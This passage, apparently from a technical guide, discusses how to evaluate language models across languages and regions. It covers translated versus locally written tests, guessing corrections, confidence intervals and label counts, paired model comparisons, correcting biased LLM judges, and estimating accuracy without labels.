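| Igbo | 34.2 | 33.5 | 13.2 |
| Yoruba | 27.5 | 26.6 | 11.2 |

Each row keeps the language fixed, so language can't explain why the models' English scores were about 30 points lower on Nigeria than on the other two countries. Each column keeps the country fixed, and moving from English to Yoruba lowered scores by 9 points on Nigeria and by 22 to 24 on the UK and the US.

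Moving from English to Yoruba reduces the models' scores by almost the same proportion for all three countries. The Yoruba score is 56 per cent of the English score for Nigeria, 56 per cent for the UK and 53 per cent for the US. The smaller drop in points on Nigeria therefore does not mean that the models handle Yoruba better when the subject is Nigerian. They got only 20 per cent right in English, so they could not have lost 22 points.

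The same is true of the gap between countries. It shrinks from about 30 points in English to 16 in Yoruba, but in every language the Nigerian score is about 40 per cent of the British one. Afolabi and colleagues describe the effect of missing knowledge as more than three times the largest language effect, comparing the 30-point gap between countries with the 9 points lost to language on Nigerian questions. On the UK and US questions, where scores started higher, the language effect is 22 to 24 points, so missing knowledge still matters more, but by much less than a factor of three.

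Multiple-choice scores need a correction for guessing before a comparison like this. When Etxaniz and colleagues switched from English to Basque, the original 70-billion-weight Llama 2 lost 23.5 points on global questions and 11.8 on local ones. Guessing among three options scores 33.3 on average. Although the model lost fewer points on local questions, its margin above guessing fell by about three-quarters, from 15.8 points to 4.1. On global questions the margin fell by about half, from 44.3 points to 20.9.

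Afolabi and colleagues also kept the questions in the Nigerian languages but asked for answers in English. The average score changed by less than 2 points in each language, so writing the answer in that language was not the main difficulty. The models' average was 9 points higher when the question was in English. Where a model answered correctly only when asked in English, it knew the fact and may have misread the Yoruba question. They therefore go too far in concluding that a model doesn't know a Nigerian fact if it fails on it in Yoruba.

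The Nigerian deficit may also depend on the kind of fact. One 2024 survey supplied 81 of the 100 Nigerian answers, and the models may know particularly little about that survey. The researchers argue that recency is not the cause, since the models did no better on questions about the 2006 census, but there were only three such questions. In a separate English test covering all 54 African countries, Claude Opus 5 scored 96 per cent on culture, 98 on politics and 26 on statistics. A test of local knowledge that covered only statistics, or left them out, would misrepresent how well the model knows Africa.

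Two of the eight models are versions of Llama 3 fine-tuned for African languages. They scored 15 and 11 per cent on Nigeria in English, and 8 and 5 per cent in Yoruba. Afolabi and colleagues did not test the original Llama model, so these figures don't show whether the fine-tuning helped, hurt or had no effect.

### Why translated tests mislead

Translating an English test changes the language but keeps the facts the same, so it measures the effect of language well. It shows little about whether a model is ready for use in another country, because translation doesn't add questions about that country's towns, laws or singers.

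Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Gold vs. Translation*, measured how well translated tests stand in for local ones. They ran 29 models on machine translations of MMLU, a broad English test of academic knowledge, and on tests that people had written in Swedish, Danish, Norwegian, Estonian and Lithuanian. They used Kendall's tau to measure how closely the two kinds of test agreed in ranking the models. Tau was 0.89 for a collection of Swedish university entrance and professional exams, and 0.51 for SwedishFacts, a set of questions about Swedish people and events.

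Local and translated scores will inevitably agree to some extent, since strong models tend to do well on everything. Thellmann and colleagues therefore predicted each local score from the model's size and its reading ability in that language, and checked whether adding the translated score improved the prediction. It clearly did in four of the seven comparisons and did so less reliably in two. There was no significant improvement for SwedishFacts, which was also the only test that required a written answer instead of a choice between options. They acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of local content from that of the format. A multiple-choice version of the same questions would separate the two.

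Local content alone didn't always change the ranking much. Tau was 0.82 for the Danish citizenship test, where an automatic classifier labelled 95 per cent of the questions culturally specific, and 0.85 for a Norwegian broadcaster's quiz. So a translated test can be a reasonable way to choose between general models.

However, a correct ranking is little help in predicting how well any of the models will do. In the Basque trivia study, the models' local and global scores had a correlation of 0.84, but on the English questions the local scores averaged 53 per cent and the global scores 80 per cent. GPT-4 Turbo, one of the best models at the time, scored 72 per cent on local questions and 92 per cent on global ones.

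A test without questions on local topics can also understate what further training achieves. When Etxaniz and colleagues asked their questions in Basque, Basque pretraining raised the largest Llama model's score by 18.0 points on global topics and 27.5 on local ones. A developer who tested only global topics would have underestimated the gain in local knowledge. If that test had been in English, the developer would have seen a small loss and missed the local gain.

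Translated tests can also exaggerate the value of a remedy. People often translate a user's question into English before giving it to the model. For the original 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, this raised scores by 16.8 points on global Basque questions but only 5.3 on local ones. For the version with Basque training, it lowered scores by 6.8 points on global questions and 18.6 on local ones.

Libovický, Helcl and colleagues (2025), in *CUS-QA*, show that even the apparent difficulty of a language can depend on where the questions come from. Native speakers wrote questions about Czechia, Slovakia and Ukraine from local Wikipedia articles and translated them into English. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then translated them into the other two local languages. Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion weights, scored as follows:

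| Country asked about | Czech (% correct) | Slovak | Ukrainian | English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czechia | 57.5 | 52.3 | 30.0 | 56.2 |
| Slovakia | 43.6 | 43.8 | 24.9 | 47.1 |
| Ukraine | 40.8 | 39.0 | 54.5 | 54.3 |

The questions differ between countries, so only comparisons along a row are fair. On questions about Ukraine, the model did as well in Ukrainian as in English, but on Czech questions it scored 30.0 per cent in Ukrainian against 57.5 in Czech. A test made up only of Czech questions translated into Ukrainian would therefore have made the model seem very weak in Ukrainian. Bad translation is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because a checker judged 90 per cent of sampled translations into Ukrainian to be perfect. The change of alphabet may have made Czech and Slovak names harder to recognise. Automatic marking adds some uncertainty because the same Llama model graded the answers,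 though its grades mostly matched those of human judges.

### Comparing places fairly

Tests that compare regions may give some regions harder questions than others. Böckling, Nosova and colleagues (2026) address this problem in *MultiGlobeQA* with a test of 46,060 questions about distances, directions, areas and other spatial relations in 201 countries and territories. Public map data covers rich cities best, so they sampled separately from 12 groups, defined by four levels of national income and three of population density.

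Even then, the high-income group contained more of the hardest question types. The researchers corrected for this by calculating what each group would have scored with the same mix of questions:

$$\text{adjusted score}_r = \sum_k w_k \times \text{accuracy}_{r,k}$$

Here w_k is the share of question type k in the whole test, and the accuracy is region r's accuracy on that type. Suppose a model correctly answers 90 per cent of easy questions and 30 per cent of hard ones in every region. A region with 80 easy and 20 hard questions would score 78 per cent, and one with 50 of each would score 60 per cent, although the model is equally good in both. With a common mix of 65 per cent easy and 35 per cent hard questions, each region scores 69 per cent.

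After this adjustment, eight of the nine models did better on high-income countries than on low-income ones when answering from memory. The differences across all nine ranged from −0.2 to 5.8 points. The models were then given the correct map facts and a tool for running calculations. All nine now did better on high-income countries, by 2.3 to 9.0 points, which suggests that missing facts were not the only cause of the gap. However, the supplied facts were typically 1.4 times as long for high-income questions, so the models may have had more to work with there.

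Supplying the facts also shows how many errors have another cause. With the facts and the tool, the best of the nine models got 65.3 per cent of the questions right, so it got at least a third wrong for reasons other than missing facts. Claude Fable 5.1, a much stronger model, got 73.4 per cent right on 109 selected questions.

Libovický and colleagues tried a cheaper version, in which a search program found passages from the local Wikipedia. Llama 3.3's score on Slovak questions about Slovakia rose from 43.8 to 76.9 per cent, which is strong evidence that the model had lacked many of the facts. Its score on Ukrainian questions about Ukraine rose only from 54.5 to 58.7 per cent. This smaller gain is hard to interpret because the search may have missed the right passage.

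Böckling and colleagues also asked their questions in 17 languages. Five models answered without supplied facts or a search tool, and their scores varied by at most 5.7 points between languages. This is weak evidence of robustness, because all five scored below 23 per cent in English, and giving the most common answer to each type of question would have scored 28.8. Qwen3.5-27B provides better evidence. Its scores varied by only 4 to 6 points when it was given facts or a search tool, which raised its English score to between 44 and 62 per cent. The instructions were in English in every case.

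A test can also compare places that share a language. *CARTE* (Almeida Carneiro, Xypolopoulos and colleagues, 2026) contains 3,132 multiple-choice questions in French about the 13 regions of mainland France and Corsica. Scores differed by 12 points between the best-known and least-known regions. Some of that gap may come from the mix of topics, because the number and type of documents available varied between regions.

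Two of their checks would be useful in other projects. They rated how specific each question was to its region by considering whether the answer would change if another region's name were substituted. If the answer would stay the same, the question may still be good, but it doesn't measure local knowledge. They also sent the 190 questions that more than 90 per cent of the models had missed back to human reviewers, who rejected 41 of them, usually because sources disagreed or more than one answer was defensible. Without this review, mistakes in the answer key would have counted as gaps in the models' knowledge.

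Other parts of the design are reasons for caution. A Gemini model wrote the questions, and people checked only a quarter of them in the first review. A newer Gemini model then scored about 95 per cent, perhaps partly because it was familiar with the style. The "hard" questions are defined as those the tested models tended to miss, so low scores on them are expected.

### Where these designs belong

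Hupkes and colleagues classify tests of generalisation by five features: the reason for the test, the kind of generalisation, the kind of shift, the origin of the shift, and the stage of training at which it occurs. GrailQA's new combinations test compositional generalisation, the Nigerian languages test generalisation across languages, and the continent grid tests generalisation across domains. The origin of the shift also varies, since the continent grid splits existing material, whereas a program generated the MultiGlobeQA questions.

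The stage of training matters most to someone who is fine-tuning a model. In the continent grid, the shift is between the fine-tuning data and the test, and the researchers controlled both. NaijaFacts, CUS-QA, CARTE and MultiGlobeQA mainly test finished models, so the shift is between the test and everything the model was trained on. These tests can still show what fine-tuning changed if the developer runs them before and after it.

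### A checklist

1. List the ways in which real use will differ from the training data, such as new sites, question forms, languages or countries. Start with the difference that is most likely to cause expensive mistakes.
2. Before training, set aside whole groups for each difference. Remove near-duplicates of the test examples from the training set.
3. Build a control test and one test for each difference. Add a small test in which everything changes at once, and keep it unused until the end.
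4. To test a language, translate the same questions and have a speaker check names and endings. To test a place, ask people who know it to write new questions.
5. Include inputs for which the right response is "none" or "I don't know".
6. Run the base model and the fine-tuned model on every test, with a prompt that suits each. Count unreadable answers separately from wrong ones.
7. Work out what guessing, or always giving the most common answer, would score. Report losses both in points and as a share of what the model had above that level.
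8. When comparing regions, use the same mix of question types. When comparing training regions, use the same number of training examples.
9. Give the model the missing facts for some of the failed questions. If it still fails, look for a problem with the language, the format or the reasoning before buying more local data.
10. Have a person recheck the questions that every model misses, then decide whether there are enough left to support a conclusion.

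## How many test labels are enough

Suppose people will use a fine-tuned model for 5 subjects, in 10 languages, with 4 types of question. Testing each of the 200 combinations with 200 labels takes 40,000 labels. At two minutes a label, that is about 1,330 hours of work. It would cost roughly $37,000 to $50,000 at the rates Zouhar and colleagues paid their linguists, and about $670,000 at the $500 an hour that Hendrycks and colleagues assumed for lawyers.

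Changing one thing at a time takes far fewer labels. It requires a control test and one test for each of the 4 other subjects, 9 other languages and 3 other question types. At 200 labels each, these 17 tests would take 3,400 labels. That is still a lot of work, but many of the tests need fewer than 200.

### Which tests come first

A test's rough priority is the share of real questions it covers, times the chance that the model gets such a question wrong, times the harm a wrong answer does. Suppose 30 per cent of the questions put to a clinic's assistant are about opening hours in English and 1 per cent are about drug doses in Basque. If a wrong dose is 100 times as harmful as a wrong opening time, and the model is three times as likely to make a mistake in Basque, the dose questions have ten times the priority. Ranking by use alone would put them near the bottom. These inputs are guesses,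 but when the difference is tenfold, the ranking can still be right even if some of them are well off.

Existing test results can improve the guesses. Public reading tests, for example, showed that Llama was weak in Basque, and checking them costs nothing.

### What 100 questions can show

A test score is an estimate based on a sample of questions. If a model gets a share p̂ of n independent questions right, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval for its true accuracy is

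$$\hat{p} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}}$$

If a developer repeated the test many times with new questions, about 95 per cent of these intervals should contain the true accuracy. In small tests fewer of them do. The formula even gives a margin of zero for a model that gets all 20 questions right. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found in simulations that the usual interval contained the truth only 92.5 per cent of the time with 100 questions. They recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which is

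$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

For 20 right answers out of 20, the Wilson interval runs from 84 to 100 per cent. These are the intervals for the Durangaldea travel system, which had 100 test questions in each language:

| Language | Correct calls out of 100 | 95% interval (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Basque | 24 | 17 to 33 |
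| French | 64 | 54 to 73 |
| Spanish | 81 | 72 to 87 |
| Catalan | 86 | 78 to 91 |
| Galician | 93 | 86 to 97 |

For Basque, 100 questions are enough to show that the system fails this test, because it would be useless even at 33 per cent. But 100 questions are far too few to rank Spanish and Catalan. Catalan leads by 5 points, with an interval from −5 to +15. If the true gap is 5 points, a developer would need about 860 questions in each language to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it.

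Two scores can be distinguishable even when their intervals overlap. The French and Spanish intervals overlap slightly, but the interval for the difference between the two scores runs from about 5 to 29 points.

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many labels. For a model with about 80 per cent accuracy, 100 labels give a margin of about 8 points either side, 400 give 4 and 1,600 give 2. A developer can therefore start with a small batch. If a model gets only 5 of the first 20 questions right, its true accuracy is probably between 11 and 47 per cent, so a developer who needs 80 per cent can stop there and fix the model. The developer should decide the size of each round beforehand, because adding labels until the score looks good makes the margin of error misleading.

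Detecting rare but dangerous errors takes a larger test. If a model makes no dangerous errors in 200 answers, its true rate of such errors could still be as high as 1.5 per cent.

These margins assume that questions are independent, and translated questions aren't. MGSM, the maths test that Huang and colleagues used, consists of the same 250 problems in each language. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) calculated that a model's average score on 2,500 such questions had a standard error of 0.86 points if he treated them all as separate and 1.62 points if he allowed for the translations. The 2,500 questions therefore gave only about as much information as 700 independent ones. Specimens from one site or questions from one template cause the same problem. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard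 errors in typical language model tests are 40 to 60 per cent too small. A reported margin of 4 points would then need to be 7 to 10.

### Two models on the same questions

Comparing two models usually takes fewer labels if both answer the same questions. Suppose that a developer gives 200 questions to an old model and a new one, with these invented results:

| | Old model right | Old model wrong |
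|---|---|---|
| New model right | 140 | 18 |
| New model wrong | 6 | 36 |

The new model scores 79 per cent and the old one 73. If each model had answered a different set of 200 questions, the interval for the 6-point difference would run from −2 to 14, so the new model might be worse. But they answered the same questions, and 176 of these were either easy enough for both models or too hard for both. The comparison depends on the other 24, which the new model won by 18 to 6. Give each question a difference d of 1 if only the new model is right, −1 if only the old one is, and 0 otherwise. The margin is then

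$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{\text{Var}(d)}{n}} = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.1164}{200}} \approx 4.7 \text{ points}$$

and the interval runs from about 1 to 11. Without pairing, a margin this small would take about 620 questions for each model.

Testing two models on the same questions saves more labels when the models behave similarly. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) notes that similar models tend to do similarly on each question. This should often be true of a base model and its fine-tuned version. In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) compared human scores for pairs of translation systems in six datasets from the WMT competition. Giving the two systems different source texts instead of the same ones raised the variance of the difference between their scores by an average of 16 per cent in one dataset and 181 per cent in another.

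The labels in an answer key can be reused to test any number of models, but if people have to judge each output, as they do with translations, every extra model needs its own judgements.

Small improvements still take a lot of questions to detect. In an example with plausible assumptions, Miller calculates that detecting a 3-point gap 80 per cent of the time takes 969 questions. In another of his examples, with 198 questions, asking each model every question ten times instead of once lowers the smallest detectable gap from 13.2 to 7.5 points. The repetition averages out randomness in the models' answers, and it needs no new labels if a program can mark the answers.

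Running more tests makes a false alarm more likely. If a developer runs 17 independent tests and nothing is wrong, the chance that at least one looks significant at the usual 5 per cent level is 58 per cent. Making every interval about one and a half times as wide would correct for this, but collecting fresh labels for the tests that look bad is often a better use of money. *evalci* (2026) re-analysed a public comparison of many models and found that a third of the gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were not significant after a similar correction. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) compared six models on 1,497 questions and concluded that ranking claims need both paired comparisons and a correction for multiple tests.

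### Correcting an automatic judge

A developer may have thousands of unlabelled questions from the new domain but only enough money to label 200 answers. A language model can judge all the answers cheaply, but its judgements may be biased. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos et al., 2023) showed how to combine these judgements with human labels. The model scores every answer, people label a small random sample, and the developer uses the average difference between the two on that sample to correct the model's overall average.

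Let Y be a person's verdict on an answer (1 for right, 0 for wrong) and f the judge's verdict. With n labelled items and N unlabelled ones, marked here with a tilde, the estimate is

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \tilde{f}_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(f_i - Y_i)$$

The first term is the judge's average and the second is its average error. Because the two terms come from separate items, their variances add up:

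$$\text{Var}(\hat{\theta}) = \frac{\sigma^2_{f-Y}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_f}{N}$$

Suppose that the model's true accuracy is 60 per cent and the judge agrees with people 85 per cent of the time. Its mistakes are equally common in both directions. The variance of people's verdicts is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, so 200 human labels alone give a margin of 1.96 × √(0.24/200), or 6.8 points. The difference f − Y is 0 for 85 per cent of the answers and either 1 or −1 for the rest, so its variance is 0.15. With 10,000 unlabelled items, the margin becomes

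$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.15}{200} + \frac{0.24}{10{,}000}} \approx 5.5 \text{ points}$$

Without the judge, the same margin would require about 310 human labels, so the judge's scores on 10,000 answers replace only about 110 labels. Scoring more unlabelled answers would hardly help, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from estimating the judge's error from only 200 human-labelled answers.

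Correcting the judge's bias can matter more than narrowing the interval. If the judge wrongly passes 12 per cent of all answers and wrongly fails 3 per cent, its labels still match human labels 85 per cent of the time. Its labels alone would give an accuracy of 69 per cent, with a margin of error of less than one point. Correcting them with the human-labelled sample would bring the estimate back to about 60 per cent.

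An inaccurate judge can make this method worse than using the human labels alone. In the example, this happens when the judge's error rate exceeds about 24 per cent. For a model with 90 per cent accuracy, the limit is about 9 per cent, so testing a better model requires a more accurate judge. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 agreed with people on 68.34 per cent of about 55,000 comparisons between chatbots. In the example, a judge with that agreement rate would widen the margin from 6.8 to 7.9 points.

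*PPI++* (2023) fixes this by multiplying the judge's verdicts by a weight λ in both terms of the estimate. A useless judge gets a weight near zero, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the human labels. With the best weight, the margin is 6.4 points for the judge with 68 per cent agreement and 5.0 for the one with 85 per cent. The share of labels saved is roughly the squared correlation between the judge's scores and human scores. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) recommends using a judge only if this figure is at least 0.4.

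Gao and colleagues tested the method on the WMT data by hiding most of the human scores. When they compared systems using only scores from GEMBA, the prompted grader, the 95 per cent intervals contained the true difference only about 30 per cent of the time. The corrected intervals contained it close to 95 per cent of the time and were narrower than those from human scores alone.

They also found that the standard significance test could give too many false alarms with few human labels. Sources disagree about how many labels are enough. Arawjo sets a minimum of 15, while *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) used at least 200 because the corrections became unstable below that. The 2025 paper estimated how several variables relate to an outcome, which is harder than estimating an average.

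The human-labelled sample must also come from the same population as the unlabelled items, so English labels can't correct a judge's bias in Basque. A random sample from all ten languages gives a fair overall average, but it may overcorrect in some languages and undercorrect in others. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) warns that scores can be biased or unstable when a judge's quality varies across the test.

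### Judges in languages and subjects they know badly

A judge is least trustworthy when it has the same gaps in knowledge as the model it is testing. Suppose a model gets 30 per cent of Yoruba questions right, and the judge passes all the right answers and half the wrong ones because it makes the same errors as the model. The measured accuracy would then be 65 per cent. Two hundred human labels would correct this estimate, but without a tuned weight on the judge's scores, the margin of error would be 6.7 percentage points, slightly wider than the 6.4 points from the labels alone.

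Researchers often skip checking model judges against human labels in low-resource languages, where the check matters most. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) surveyed 33 papers that used language models as judges. Twenty-three compared the judge with human or reference labels in at least one language, and eight made no direct check. Three of those eight covered low-resource languages, including Nepali and Yoruba. Another project built a dialogue judge for five languages but compared its judgments with human ones only in English. Fifteen of the 33 papers relied on a single family of judge models.

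The survey also cites evidence that judges get worse in such languages. One study found that judges agreed less with human raters in Bengali and Odia. Another found that GPT-4 tended to give higher scores than people did when people disagreed with each other, especially in languages with little training text or a non-Latin script. A developer who trusted such a judge would therefore tend to overestimate the model in the languages where it is weakest.

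In *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Fu and Liu (2025) tested whether LLM judges gave the same verdict on the same material in different languages. They measured consistency with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. GPT-4o did best, but its highest scores were only 0.54 for yes-or-no verdicts and 0.32 for grades. Aya Expanse, which its developer had fine-tuned on many languages, was not clearly more consistent. These models are now old, and newer judges may do better.

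A consistent judge isn't necessarily accurate, however. In *When Languages Disagree* (2026), an unmodified judge was more consistent on MMLU-ProX, a translated knowledge test, than on XStoryCloze, which asks for the right ending to a story (kappa of 0.55 against 0.24). But it was right only 56 per cent of the time on MMLU-ProX, compared with 74 per cent on XStoryCloze. The tasks differ in difficulty, but a developer who used consistency to decide where to trust the judge would have chosen the task on which it was less accurate.

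High agreement with people doesn't guarantee that a judge will compare systems correctly either. If a judge matches people on 95 per cent of each system's answers but all its mistakes favour the same system, it will show a 10-point gap between two equally good systems. In Arawjo's simulations with ratings from 1 to 5, for several agreement measures, the risk of such false findings was highest at values between 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers usually call "almost perfect".

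There is less direct evidence for expert fields. The survey names medicine and law across languages as subjects for future work. The labelling model behind VersaPRM became far less accurate without the correct answers and definitions, which suggests giving a judge a reference answer whenever one exists. A reference answer may not be enough for a new statute or a local treatment guideline, because judges sometimes ignore it and rely on prior knowledge, according to evidence cited in the survey. When it isn't enough, an expert in the field has to label the sample.

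### Estimates without any new labels

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) estimates accuracy from the model's confidence. Suppose a model gets 850 of 1,000 labelled in-domain examples right. The developer finds the threshold that the model's confidence exceeds on exactly 850 of the 1,000 examples. If its confidence exceeds the same threshold on 70 per cent of the unlabelled examples from the new domain, its estimated accuracy there is 70 per cent.

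The estimates were off by an average of 1.6 points for a small BERT model fine-tuned on Amazon reviews and by about 7 points for one that classified online comments. With images, the average error was 4 to 10 points if the new images showed familiar subtypes of an object and 7 to 18 points if they showed new ones. The method is therefore least accurate on unfamiliar material, where developers most need it.

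Estimating accuracy from a model's confidence fails when confidence stops matching correctness. A model that has learned that "it doesn't run" is a complaint may be just as confident when the phrase is praise for a mascara. Garg and colleagues prove that no method can estimate accuracy under every kind of shift without labels or further assumptions, because the inputs alone can't show whether the right answers have changed. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) adds that estimates based only on the tested model become less reliable under a shift because its predictions are biased, and uses a second, more general model to improve them.

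Another approach is to predict a model's out-of-domain accuracy from its in-domain accuracy. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found that models with higher in-domain accuracy usually had higher out-of-domain accuracy too, in a strong linear relationship across many image models. A developer who knows both scores for several models can fit a line and use it to predict a new model's out-of-domain accuracy. This still requires out-of-domain labels to score the earlier models. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) avoids that requirement by using how often pairs of models give the same answer, which can be measured without labels.

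The line can fail in several ways. The 2021 study found weaker relationships on some artificially corrupted images and on a tissue classification dataset. In *LCA-on-the-Line* (2024), models trained on images alone and models trained on images and text fell on two separate lines, so a line fitted to one family would give wrong predictions for the other. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy labels combined with irrelevant features can reverse the relationship. The line can also fail for language models. The 100 copies of BERT that McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned had nearly identical in-domain scores, but their out-of-domain scores varied widely.

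A recent test on language models had better results, but under easier conditions. *Operadic consistency* (2026) measures how consistent a model's own answers are on questions that require several steps. For each of four question sets, the researchers fitted a line between consistency and accuracy for eleven models and used it to predict the accuracy of a twelfth. The average error was 3.0 points and the largest was 13.1. Fitting each line required the eleven models' accuracy on the same question set, so that set had to be labelled already. The experiment doesn't show that a line fitted in one domain works in another.

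A developer may also want to know whether a good result in one new domain predicts a good result in the next. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) points out that models with better in-domain scores tend to do better everywhere, which makes results in any two new domains look related. It therefore removes the effect of the in-domain score before comparing results across new domains.

These estimates are most useful for deciding where to use labels. A large predicted drop is a good reason to test a language or subject early. If mistakes there would be dangerous, it should be tested even when the predicted drop is small.
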